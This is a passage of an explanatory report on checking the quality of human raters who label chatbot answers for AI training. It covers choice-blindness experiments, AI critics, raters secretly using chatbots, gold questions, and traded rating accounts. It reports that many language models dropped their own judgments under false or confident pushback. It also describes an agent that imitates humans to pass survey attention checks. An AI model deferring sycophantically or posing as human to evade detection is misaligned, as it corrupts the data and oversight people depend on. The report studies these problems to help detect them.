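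The advantage depends on δ, for which Liu and colleagues assume a range of values in their comparison. They argue that δ should be small for a careful rater, which is plausible for clear pairs but weaker for close ones, where she may honestly choose differently the second time. If careful raters matched their earlier labels only 80% of the time, the vendor would need about 530 repeats, still far fewer than 2,800.

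The vendor would also misjudge people if it guessed δ wrong. If it assumed that careful raters match their own earlier answers 95% of the time when the true figure was 85%, it would calculate an effort rate of 0.78 for someone who had read every item carefully.

The formula may be too pessimistic because it treats a rater as either careful both times she sees a pair or careless both times. If her attention varied independently between the two occasions, a rater with an effort rate of 0.8 would match herself only 79% of the time, and it would take about 41 repeats to detect her carelessness. But memory can make repeats less effective, because a rater who recognises a pair can repeat her earlier answer without reading the pair again. The copies therefore have to appear far enough apart for her to forget.

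The more serious weakness is that a rater can be consistent without being careful. Someone who always picks the longer answer will give the same label every time an item is repeated, and will score higher than a careful rater who sometimes changes her mind. So will someone who copies labels from a fixed source, such as a shared answer list. Adding more repeated items would only make the vendor more confident in these raters.

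Software can catch raters who always click the first answer by showing them the same item again with the two answers in reverse order. These raters will contradict themselves every time. Reversing the order doesn't catch raters who choose the longer answer, because they will choose the same answer both times.

Repeated items also don't reveal a lack of expertise. A conscientious lay rater who misses a wrong dose on Monday will probably miss it again on Thursday. An expert audit could catch her mistake if the auditor is a pharmacist. Repeated items are therefore most useful for catching raters who guess, which is what expert audits of close pairs do worst.

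### Written reasons

A vendor can learn more from each label by asking the rater to explain it, as raters on OpenAI's Project Lily do when they critique the replies.

Written reasons can show that a rater in the minority is right. If a pharmacist disagrees with four lay raters, her label alone looks like a mistake, but if she writes that the recommended dose is ten times too high, a reviewer can check the dose. Reasons also help when two raters disagree about whether a long answer is better than a short one, because the reviewer can see whether either rater mentions anything in the answers themselves.

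A reason is weaker evidence that the rater compared the answers before she chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a psychological method for studying "choice blindness", people's failure to notice that someone has swapped the thing they chose. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

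Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and gave each 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public preference data. Participants read each conversation and its two answers, then chose the better answer. On half of the trials, a new page showed one answer under a heading that called it the participant's choice, and asked for a reason. In four of these ten trials, the page showed the answer the participant had rejected. The page didn't label the answer A or B, or show the other one. The software blocked copying and pasting and didn't accept reasons that were too short or repetitive.

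Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 didn't object to any of their four. The reasons they gave for answers they hadn't chosen were as long as genuine reasons and took as long to write.

One conversation was about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

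A reviewer who knew that Lucifer isn't a planet would have rejected that reason, so it is still worth checking written reasons for factual mistakes. But she couldn't tell from a sensible reason whether the rater had preferred that answer, clicked at random or hit the wrong button. The experiment suggests that people can write a convincing defence of whichever answer they are shown. A rater who skims both answers, picks one and then reads it closely enough to praise it could write the same reason as a careful rater.

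The 91% figure is based on objections, so it probably understates how many people noticed something. Nine of the 39 participants who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed that the website had made a mistake and that they should fill in the box anyway, or the questions may have made them suspicious in hindsight. Either way, a vendor would be left with a wrong label in the data and a plausible reason beside it.

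Some swaps may also have been easy to miss because the two answers were quite similar, even though Wu left out pairs whose answers differed by a tenth of their text or less. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close or that many participants paid little attention. Someone with no strong preference has less reason to object to a swap. The experiment doesn't show how often a physician would overlook a swap between a safe answer and a dangerous one.

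The vendor could ask for the reason before the choice, or require the rater to say what is wrong with the rejected answer. She would then have to read both answers, though she could still use a chatbot to write the reasons.

### AI systems as reviewers

Reading raters' written reasons takes time, so some projects use a language model for part of the work. *PrivacyAlign* used one to find raters who wrote vague explanations.

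OpenAI had already tried a more ambitious kind of AI review in 2024. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of ChatGPT's answers. Contractors compared several critiques of the same code and rated how thorough and accurate they were. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Most of the training examples contained planted bugs, so the contractors could see whether a critique had found a known mistake.

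On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to those written by people in 63% of cases. But the models invented bugs and complained about trivial details much more often than people did. Giving a person the model's draft reduced this problem and produced more thorough critiques than people wrote alone. Reviewers often deleted the model's comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own. A reviewer who starts from an AI draft may therefore miss much of what the AI missed.

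The researchers also ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of it wasn't code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person read the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person reread "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

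The comparison shows that the critic helped reviewers decide where to look, but it doesn't show that the critic found four times as many errors. The 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged, and the 6% to answers that nobody had singled out. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, it would have led reviewers to serious problems in 6% of all answers, the same share as a second reading of every answer. A reviewer who sees a confident critique may also be more willing to lower a rating. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors that had passed one rater, and a lab could have saved reviewers a lot of reading by having them start with the flagged answers.

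In 2026, human reviewers on at least some of OpenAI's projects are not allowed to use AI to review work or write feedback, according to the internal document that Cox quotes. The ban also covers Grammarly and AI translation. It is useful because a rater and a reviewer who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree even when the chatbot is wrong. The lab can still run its own critic on the finished labels.

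Wu used AI reviewers to analyse the swapped-choice experiment, and the results show why agreement between models needs checking. Two models sorted the reasons by whether the participant had spotted the swap, and they agreed perfectly. Four others judged which of the two answers each reason described. A manual check of their verdicts changed three borderline cases. Three further models then reviewed the reasons that seemed to describe the swapped answer, and 13 more classifications changed.

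Wu also tested whether 15 models would stick to their own judgments. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. The next message calmly said it had chosen the other answer and asked why that answer was better. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33%. When the models had given their choice without an explanation, four of them accepted the claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

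Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another version, the message correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models for which Wu ran this version correctly, the median model switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time.

These models included several small or older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini, so the percentages don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026. Some of the changed answers may also have been reasonable, since many of the pairs were close. But if a vendor shows an AI reviewer the rater's label and a confident reason for it, the AI may simply repeat the rater's judgment. The vendor can reduce that risk by recording the AI's choice before showing it the rater's.

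## Raters who use AI to do the rating

In September 2026, Cox reported that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed several raters for using AI to do their work. One contractor called this "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said there were "tons" of cases in a group of thousands. Another, who had felt no joy in the job and "just needed a little boost", admitted to using AI and shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

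Reviewers on these projects look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as frequent em dashes) and very fast work. Their instructions are to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which are described as unreliable in the instructions. Scale AI had earlier advised supervisors on its Bulba Experts programme to use them. Reviewers also must not tell raters what made them suspicious, because the raters could then hide their AI use better.

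Mercor's contracts ban raters from using AI to do their tasks. The company says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so, but didn't explain in its statement what counts as confirmation. Contractors who are unsure whether a piece of work is AI-generated post it in Slack channels and ask. One of them told Cox that "usually the answer is yes". But the people answering have only the same clues, and they never learn whether they were right unless the rater confesses.

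A reviewer who correctly suspects that a rater used AI may still not know whether the label is bad. The rater might have compared two answers herself and had a chatbot tidy up her explanation, or she might have asked the chatbot which answer was better. She could submit the same chatbot-like paragraph either way, but in the second case the label isn't a human judgment. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, warns about cases in which AI shapes the response itself and not just its wording, because the data still look human.

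### How common it is

The best-known estimates of AI use come from crowd platforms and date from 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, studied Mechanical Turk workers who summarised research abstracts. The researchers trained a classifier on chatbot summaries and on summaries people wrote before chatbots were common, then used it to estimate how many new summaries came from a chatbot.

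In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on Prolific a few weeks later, asking 168 people to summarise medical abstracts without giving them any rules about AI. The classifier put AI use at 33% to 35%, depending on the calculation, which was slightly below the Mechanical Turk estimates. Records of copying, which the classifier had not used, supported its results. The classifier marked 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text, compared with 9% when the worker had not.

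Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 Prolific users, according to TechRound, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Xu had heard about the problem from a colleague who had noticed answers that were unusually long, free of typos and suspiciously nice. The share of answers that involved AI could be much lower than 34%, because those people may have used it for only some of their answers. But some people may not have admitted using AI, so the survey could also understate its use.

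Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen AI use. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen it. One suspicious answer in a thousand would be enough for a researcher to say yes, so these figures don't measure what share of crowd workers use AI. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.

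These figures also may not apply to the raters on OpenAI's projects. Summarising a medical abstract is laborious, and a chatbot can do it easily, so people have an unusually strong reason to use one. However, chatbots have improved a lot since 2023, and many more people use them. A well-paid physician has more to lose than a crowd worker, but may also gain more by finishing a long task quickly.

All four studies concern written text. None measured how often raters let a chatbot choose between two answers. Delegating that choice saves a rater less effort than delegating an essay, but it also leaves less evidence, because there is only a click to inspect. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studied such labels, but it had to use simulated cheating because real datasets don't record who cheated.

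### What copying does to a majority vote

Suppose three raters each choose the correct one of two answers 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is correct if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time.

Now suppose two of the raters copy the same model, which is also right 80% of the time. They always agree, so they outvote the third rater whenever she disagrees. The majority answer is therefore always the model's answer, and it is right only 80% of the time. But the average agreement rate across the three pairs of raters rises from 68% to 79%.

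Dawid and Skene's method would give more weight to the wrong raters, as with the lay raters who all missed a wrong dose. It would estimate the two copiers' accuracy at 100% and the honest rater's at 68%, though all three are right 80% of the time.

Raters may also copy only occasionally. The table assumes that each of the three raters copies a given share of her labels, chosen at random, from the same model and chooses the rest independently. It again assumes that the raters and the model are right 80% of the time.

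| Share of labels copied | Agreement between two raters | Majority is right | Majority is wrong when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 89.6% | 10% |
| One third | 72% | 87.1% | 45% |
| Two thirds | 82% | 82.5% | 82% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 100% |

If raters copy a third of their labels from a chatbot, the accuracy of the majority label falls by only 2.5 percentage points, which a lab might easily overlook. But about 70% of the wrong majority labels then match the chatbot's mistakes, compared with 20% if nobody copies. A reward model can average out scattered errors, but it will learn a consistent one, such as a chatbot's preference for confident answers.

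### Gold questions

Gold questions catch a rater who copies a model's answers only if the model gets some of them wrong. Suppose a vendor gives raters 20 questions with two possible answers each and removes anyone who scores below 80%. A rater who copies a model that is right on 95% of such questions passes 99.7% of the time, while an honest rater who is right on 85% passes 83% of the time. The vendor therefore removes about one in six of these honest raters and almost none of the copiers.

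Liu and colleagues proposed finding gold questions by selecting pairs where a reward model rates one answer as almost certainly better. Other models will probably choose the same answer. The questions still catch raters who guess, as intended, but a rater who asks a chatbot would do very well on them.

A vendor could add questions that popular chatbots get wrong and experts get right, such as one asking raters to judge a well-written reply that gives a wrong drug dose. A rater who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as a particular chatbot would stand out. But honest raters would get some of these questions wrong too. If careful lay raters miss each of five such questions half the time, about 3% of them will miss all five, or about 300 people in a workforce of 10,000. The vendor would also have to replace the questions as chatbots improved.

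### Attention checks and automated agents

Chatbots can easily follow an instruction to pick a given option. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that fills in whole surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. He tested it 300 times on each of 20 attention checks from published research, giving it a new fictional identity for each run. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

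Westwood also tried tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution or writing code in the programming language Fortran. An AI that completes them reveals that it isn't human. His program passed by declining 97.7% of the time, as a typical person would. It was instructed to imitate human limitations, so a rater using a chatbot without such instructions might still fail.

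Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood treats three problems as one: a person getting help from a chatbot, a program completing a survey after a person gives it the link, and a program maintaining an account by itself. Platforms such as Prolific also keep account histories and device records, which Westwood's program never had to get past. One of the five critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between the three problems is sound. The raters in Cox's report were real people with real accounts, so identity records would not have exposed them.

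Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common fully automated respondents are. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person to measure how often each test wrongly flags a human. Five tests separated people from commercial AI agents well. The best one checked for inhuman typing, such as very fast or uniform keystrokes. Another included an instruction to give an unlikely response, written in transparent text that an AI agent can read but a person can't see.

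Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five. On the seven online platforms, failure rates ranged from 6% on Prolific, which wasn't significantly higher than in person, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. A Prolific-funded study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found a similar pattern, flagging under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Its detection tool made no mistakes on 125 AI-completed and 124 human-completed surveys. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool and that Prolific has a financial stake in the result.

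These results are reassuring about automated respondents on most platforms, but less so about raters who ask a chatbot for help. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues say their tests may miss such people. When a person worked alongside ChatGPT Atlas, one of the commercial agents, the five tests caught 67% of the responses, compared with 100% when agents worked alone. The most effective test also measures typing, so it would not work when raters only click to choose the response they prefer.

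Cost may also deter automated survey fraud more than automated rating. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that the researchers never detected, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and participants earned $1. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, and a Project Lily rater paid $50 an hour would earn almost $19 in that time. Automating a rating task might cost more or less than automating a survey, but a few dollars wouldn't deter someone who earned that much.

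### Agreement, with the chatbot's opinion taken out

A rater who copies a good model can score well on ordinary agreement checks. In the 14 political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, all but the oldest of 13 language models agreed with the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. The 165 crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less. If a vendor had compared its crowd workers with experts on these tasks, a worker who secretly copied a recent model would have looked like one of the best.

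Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest a way to correct for this. The lab labels the same pairs with a popular model and then examines the pairs on which the model gave the same answer as a separate group. Within each group, it compares how often two raters agree on the same pair with how often their labels match on two different pairs:

score = agreement on the same pair − agreement on different pairs

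For example, suppose honest raters choose the first answer on 80% of the pairs where the lab's model prefers it. Labels from two honest raters on two different pairs from this group would match 68% of the time. If the raters agree 76% of the time when they see the same pair, their score is the difference, 8 points, which reflects something they both noticed and the model didn't. A rater who copies the model always chooses the first answer on these pairs. She agrees with an honest rater 80% of the time, more than another honest rater would, but her score is zero because they would agree just as often on different pairs.

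The researchers tested this on 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each labeled by four people on Prolific. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, chose at random or almost always gave the most common rating. They then calculated the chance that each method would rank a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheater. A coin flip would score 50%. Plain agreement scored 65%, Dawid and Skene's method 68%, and the corrected score 85%. In a tenth of the simulations, plain agreement scored 40% or less, which means it usually ranked the cheater higher.

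An accuracy of 85% is useful for deciding whose work to inspect, but too low for dismissing people automatically. Some of the original raters scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had difficult items or were careless. The correction works best when the lab correctly guesses which model the raters are using, and it is much less effective against raters who form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's. The researchers think catching such raters may require checking many labels against known answers.

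The method also works only if people's judgments contain information that the model's judgments don't. The test used GPT-4 and four weaker models, and the cheaters copied the models' answers on every item. The more accurately current models predict what careful people will choose, the harder it is to tell an honest rater from one who copies.

### Speed, pasting and writing style

Very fast work is one of the clues OpenAI's reviewers look for. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues they had seen AI use, 28 had noticed unusual speed. Speed is good evidence that a rater didn't read the material, but it doesn't show whether the rater used a chatbot or guessed. A rater who thinks over a chatbot's verdict before accepting it may take as long as anyone else.

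In July 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues tested ways to reduce AI use, including blocking copy and paste to make a chatbot less convenient. They randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of their summary task. The classifier estimated AI use at 27.6% with no restrictions, 24.1% with pasting disabled, 24.0% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI, and 15.8% when they did both. A gentler request for a summary "in your own words" had no clear effect.

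Disabling pasting also removes evidence, since a record of copied text was one of the better signs of AI use, though an imperfect one. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Some of them may have had innocent reasons, such as looking up a word or moving a draft from another program. Disabling pasting is even less effective for preference labels, because a rater can read a chatbot's verdict and click on the answer without pasting anything.

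Asking raters whether they used AI works poorly. In the same experiment, the clearest cases were 31 workers who had either finished impossibly fast or pasted in text left over from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted to using AI. Another 31 admitted it among the remaining 689 workers, and the researchers would have missed them by looking only for the clearest cases.

Writing style can help reveal AI use only when the rater has to write something, which is one reason to ask for explanations. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, researchers used to consider open-ended justifications the best way to screen out bots, since early bots could click on options but not write sensibly. Chatbots can now write sensible answers, and *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in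 which people correctly recognised AI-written texts only 40.45% of the time.

Comparing texts from different raters can reveal signs of AI use that a reviewer would miss by reading one rater's work at a time. In the Prolific experiments, AI-written summaries scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity to one another, compared with 27.1% for human-written ones. Fourteen of the 44 researchers had noticed suspicious similarities between different workers' answers.

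### False accusations

Automated detectors look for statistical patterns that also appear in some people's natural writing. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin, a detector that many universities use, has a stated false-positive rate of 4% for individual sentences. If these errors were independent, a 20-sentence explanation written by a person would have a 56% chance of having at least one sentence flagged. Vanderbilt University switched the detector off in 2023, noting that it would otherwise have wrongly flagged hundreds of student papers a year.

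OpenAI's instruction to judge the overall pattern makes sense because a single suspicious text is weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer wrongly suspects 4% of honest explanations and correctly suspects 60% of AI-written ones. If she reads ten explanations from each rater and reports anyone with at least one suspicious text, she will report 34% of honest raters. If she requires at least three, she will report 0.6% of honest raters and still catch 99% of raters who used AI for all ten.

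This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent, but they often won't be. A rater who has always liked em dashes will use them in all ten explanations, so reading more of them will make the reviewer more confident in a false accusation. It would be fairer to compare the explanations with something the rater wrote under supervision, such as an entry test, than with a general idea of how chatbots write.

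Only 5 of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues had used automated detectors, but 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and 7 had withheld payment over suspected AI use. The survey didn't establish how many of the penalized workers had used AI.

In Gizmodo's *AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway*, a copywriter named Mark said a client of three years accused him of using AI after a detector gave his article a 95% likelihood of being AI-generated. He sent the client his draft with timestamps showing how he had written it, but the relationship collapsed, and he said he lost 90% of his income.

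An Outlier worker who edited AI-written text makes a similar complaint in the Glassdoor review *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project* (2026). The worker says they scored five out of five on a quality review and were invited to a more advanced project. Outlier then permanently closed the account for four alleged violations, including unauthorised automation. The Glassdoor review is anonymous and gives only the worker's side. A perfect quality score wouldn't settle whether the worker used automation, because a rater with a capable chatbot might also submit good work.

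Keeping the clues secret makes mistakes harder to correct. If OpenAI's reviewers explained their suspicions, dishonest raters would learn what to avoid. But an honest rater who doesn't know why she is suspected can't explain that she drafted her critique in another program, or that she writes quickly because she has seen fifty similar prompts. A vendor could show the evidence to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's verdict, which would protect the clues and catch some mistakes.

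### When AI help is allowed

The case against raters using AI is weakest when an answer can be right or wrong and the model is more accurate than the rater. If two of three raters copy a model that is right 95% of the time, the majority answer is right 95% of the time, compared with 89.6% for three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time. Zhang, Pang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-assisted labelling in batches improved accuracy and speed. OpenAI's CriticGPT helped reviewers find errors in code.

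Banning AI can also lower the quality of the work. In the Prolific experiments, summaries marked as AI-written kept 40.1% of the essential keywords from the abstracts, compared with 31.2% for human-written ones. Asking people not to use AI also made the human-written summaries somewhat worse. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore caution against treating all AI use as cheating. But a lab can run a model itself for far less than it pays a rater, so a rater is worth paying only if she catches some of the model's mistakes or prefers different answers.

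People don't reliably check a model's answer when they see it before forming their own. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, describe pre-labelling, in which the rater confirms or corrects a suggested label. They call it faster and cheaper than labelling from scratch but warn that people may defer to the machine. In their example, a table gives a company's carbon emissions as 533, but an AI claims the figure is 523. A rater can catch the error by looking at the table, but may not look after confirming a hundred correct figures in a row.

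Raters' deference to AI is harder to notice when there is no answer key. In an experiment on labeling themes in community conversations, Schroeder and colleagues had five people label each excerpt and kept the labels that at least three of them chose. When raters worked without help, the kept labels included 40% of those GPT-4 had picked. When other raters saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the share rose to between 81% and 87%. All five raters agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help, and on 38% when the software had already highlighted them.

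GPT-4's suggestions didn't save raters time. Raters spent an average of 66 to 79 seconds per item with the suggestions and 54 seconds without them, though part of the difference came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Raters who saw the suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. A manager who looked only at confidence and agreement would have considered the suggestions a success.

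But the suggestions changed which labels raters chose. Unaided raters found only four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decisions on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. Schroeder and colleagues can't prove that the unaided raters were right, since the task is subjective and GPT-4 may have correctly flagged excerpts they missed. But the assisted labels mostly reflect GPT-4's interpretation of the conversations, which is a problem if the purpose was to learn how people understand them.

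Raters' use of AI is a particular problem when a lab uses their labels to test a model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the human majority with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. GPT-4's score averaged 0.47 against unaided raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both cases. A lab whose raters secretly consulted the model they were testing could see a similar rise in its score without knowing why.

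## Shared answers and traded accounts

Raters who consult the same chatbot can make the same mistakes without contacting one another. Raters can also get answers from each other. One person can run several accounts, and the person working on an account may not be the one the vendor verified.

Sharing answers and misusing accounts undermine different checks. When raters share the answers to an entry test or to gold questions, their scores no longer measure skill or care, though the raters are still separate people. If one person runs several accounts, the vendor counts the same opinion several times. If an owner rents out or sells an account, the qualifications and location on file are not those of the person doing the work.

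Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which apply to all of Scale AI's platforms, require raters to work alone and forbid them to share project content or login details, open more than one account, or buy or sell accounts. Scale AI's *Product Manager, Trust & Safety*, an advertisement for a senior job, suggests that Scale has struggled to enforce such rules. It lists "account farming" and collusion among the problems to solve, calls the company's anti-fraud work "not a mature function" and says that "fires happen weekly". The advertisement may play up the problems to attract ambitious applicants, but it is franker than Scale's statements to the press.

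### Leaked test answers

An entry test with fixed questions stops working once people who have taken it share the answers. The vendor then admits raters who can't do the work, though it may still catch them within weeks using gold questions. Leaked answers to gold questions do more harm because they can hide poor work for as long as the questions stay in use.

Suppose a vendor has 100 gold questions, the most that Appen recommends for a job, and each rater sees a random 20 of them. If ten raters pool the questions they have recognised, the share they know between them is

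1 − (1 − 20/100)¹⁰ = 89%

A newcomer who had the ten raters' list of gold answers and flipped a coin on everything else would score about 95% on gold questions, although her labels on ordinary items would be worthless. If there were 1,000 gold questions, the ten raters would together know only 18% of them, and the newcomer would score 59%.

HumanSignal recommends a large pool of gold questions, with each rater seeing a different mix. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) also warns against small pools, because workers can flag questions that keep coming back. Liu and colleagues, whose method produces a few tens to a hundred gold questions, acknowledge that such tests are vulnerable to collusion. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) showed that colluding workers can defeat gold questions even when the customer randomises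 them.

A vendor can look for leaked answers by comparing a rater's scores on old and new gold questions. Suppose she gets 49 of 50 old questions right but only 37 of 50 new ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 times. But the new questions may be harder, so the vendor should also check whether other raters' scores fell.

Raters who talk to each other aren't necessarily cheating. *Algorithms of Suspicion* (Irani, 2026), a study of account suspensions on Mechanical Turk, describes customers who set up Slack channels or join workers' forums to discuss tasks with the people doing them. If ten raters work out together what an ambiguous rule means, their labels will become more alike, even if their interpretation is wrong.

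Vendors that rely on agreement instead of gold questions can encourage raters to settle on a worthless rule. *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) analyses methods meant to separate informed from uninformed workers without known answers. It proves that workers who know the right label may do best by reporting something else that they can all coordinate on. For example, if every rater expects the others to choose the longer answer, each can protect her agreement score by choosing it too. The result is theoretical, and the paper calls for experiments to test whether real workers behave this way.

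### One person, several labels

A lab that collects three labels for an item wants three people's judgments. If one person supplies all three, the labels agree perfectly, as they would if three raters had copied the same chatbot, and her opinion counts three times on questions of taste.

Having several accounts also helps a rater get around other checks. Appen shows each gold question to a rater only once, but a rater with five accounts could see the same question five times. If the vendor bans one account for poor work, the rater can keep working with the other four.

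*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tested how collusion affects majority votes by adding simulated colluders to real datasets. The colluders all gave the same randomly chosen label on every item, and the researchers kept adding them until harmful workers supplied half of all labels. A majority vote that reweighted workers to correct for uneven participation was more robust than a simple one, and its advantage was greater against colluders than against independent spammers. But colluders who answer every item are unusually easy to spot. A team that gave each of its accounts a normal amount of work might not lose much weight in the vote.

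Random assignment protects better when the workforce is large. Suppose one person holds ten of the 1,000 accounts on a project, and the software picks three accounts at random for each item. She will hold at least two of the three on about one item in 3,700. If she holds ten of the 30 accounts on a specialist project, that rises to 25% of items. So the protection is weakest on expert work, where the lab also has the fewest people who could notice a mistake.

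Assignment may also be less random when raters compete for tasks. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, quotes an Outlier rater in Portugal who sometimes hears about new tasks at around 1 a.m. and finds them gone by morning. Some people stay up all night to get them. If a team has ten accounts online at that hour, when few other raters are, those accounts are much more likely to receive the same items.

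### The market in verified accounts

Accounts are worth buying because pay depends on where a rater appears to live. AlgorithmWatch reports that Outlier recruits worldwide and pays each country's customary rates. A rater in a low-wage country can therefore earn more on a Canadian account than on her own, even after giving half the money to its owner.

Michael Bird, a journalist, and Nathan Schepers, a software engineer, investigated this trade for AlgorithmWatch under two false identities. They began with a Facebook post that promised more than $1,000 a week and showed a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. A link in the post led to a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. The group was named after Scale's Remotasks platform but showed no sign of an official connection. The person running it used a Kenyan phone number and claimed to have Outlier accounts that were verified and based in the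 United States, Canada and the Philippines.

The reporters joined the group as "Bartolome", with a Spanish phone number. A member calling himself Felix asked for Bartolome's address and number so that he could open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name, to use himself or possibly sell. Felix disguised his connection so that he appeared to be in Spain. Bartolome's phone then received a verification message from Outlier, followed by a request for his identity document. The reporters stopped there and didn't test the document check, though a cooperating Spanish resident with a genuine document should have little trouble passing it.

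Felix's claim that he obtained ten working accounts a day is much weaker evidence, because he was trying to recruit Bartolome. Another member, Rehan, offered an account for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. Bartolome paid the $70, then another $30 at Rehan's request. Rehan then demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. Some of the accounts offered may not exist, so the number of advertisements or group members is a poor guide to how many accounts are traded.

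The reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian, and advertised for people to work on an Outlier account for 40% of its earnings, or $14 of a $35 hourly rate. A man in India offered Tudor an Indian account for $25 instead. Tudor also spoke to six people from Kenya, where Remotasks had closed in March 2024. One of them, Victor, said he could work in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and showed a Canadian account that he had used the week before. He called Tudor's offer "not bad", but said the Canadian owner gave him 50%. Jonathan, from Nairobi, sent images with dates, project names and the Italian internet address he used to work on an Italian account. Such images are better evidence than a claim alone, though someone could have altered them or borrowed them from another rater.

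A third man, Mugo, said he managed a team of raters in Kenya and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He didn't know how Outlier had detected them. He also said he was a project lead at Remotasks, which AlgorithmWatch considers unlikely because the company had left the country. Nobody has confirmed the 40 accounts either, but he had little to gain from telling a possible business partner that Outlier kept catching his team. If the number is right, Outlier does catch large operations, but this one had grown to 40 accounts first. An American student in Germany who rates for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun banning significantly more people.

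The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier didn't answer directly. It said that everyone must pass identity verification before getting work, and described "a layered system of technical safeguards, including real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection". It also said it promptly investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them as necessary, but gave no figures.

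A Business Insider investigation, quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, found the same trade on a larger scale, with at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake rating accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider alerted it. Internal documents showed that Scale had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years. The size of the Facebook market suggests strong demand, but nobody outside the vendors can tell how many accounts are traded, and the vendors may not know either. In its job advertisement, Scale asks the new manager to build ways to measure fraud rates and false positives.

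### Repeated identity checks

An identity check at sign-up doesn't show who uses the account later, so a vendor has to repeat it. Prolific asks for new video selfies at unannounced intervals and says it freezes the account of anyone who doesn't complete a check in time.

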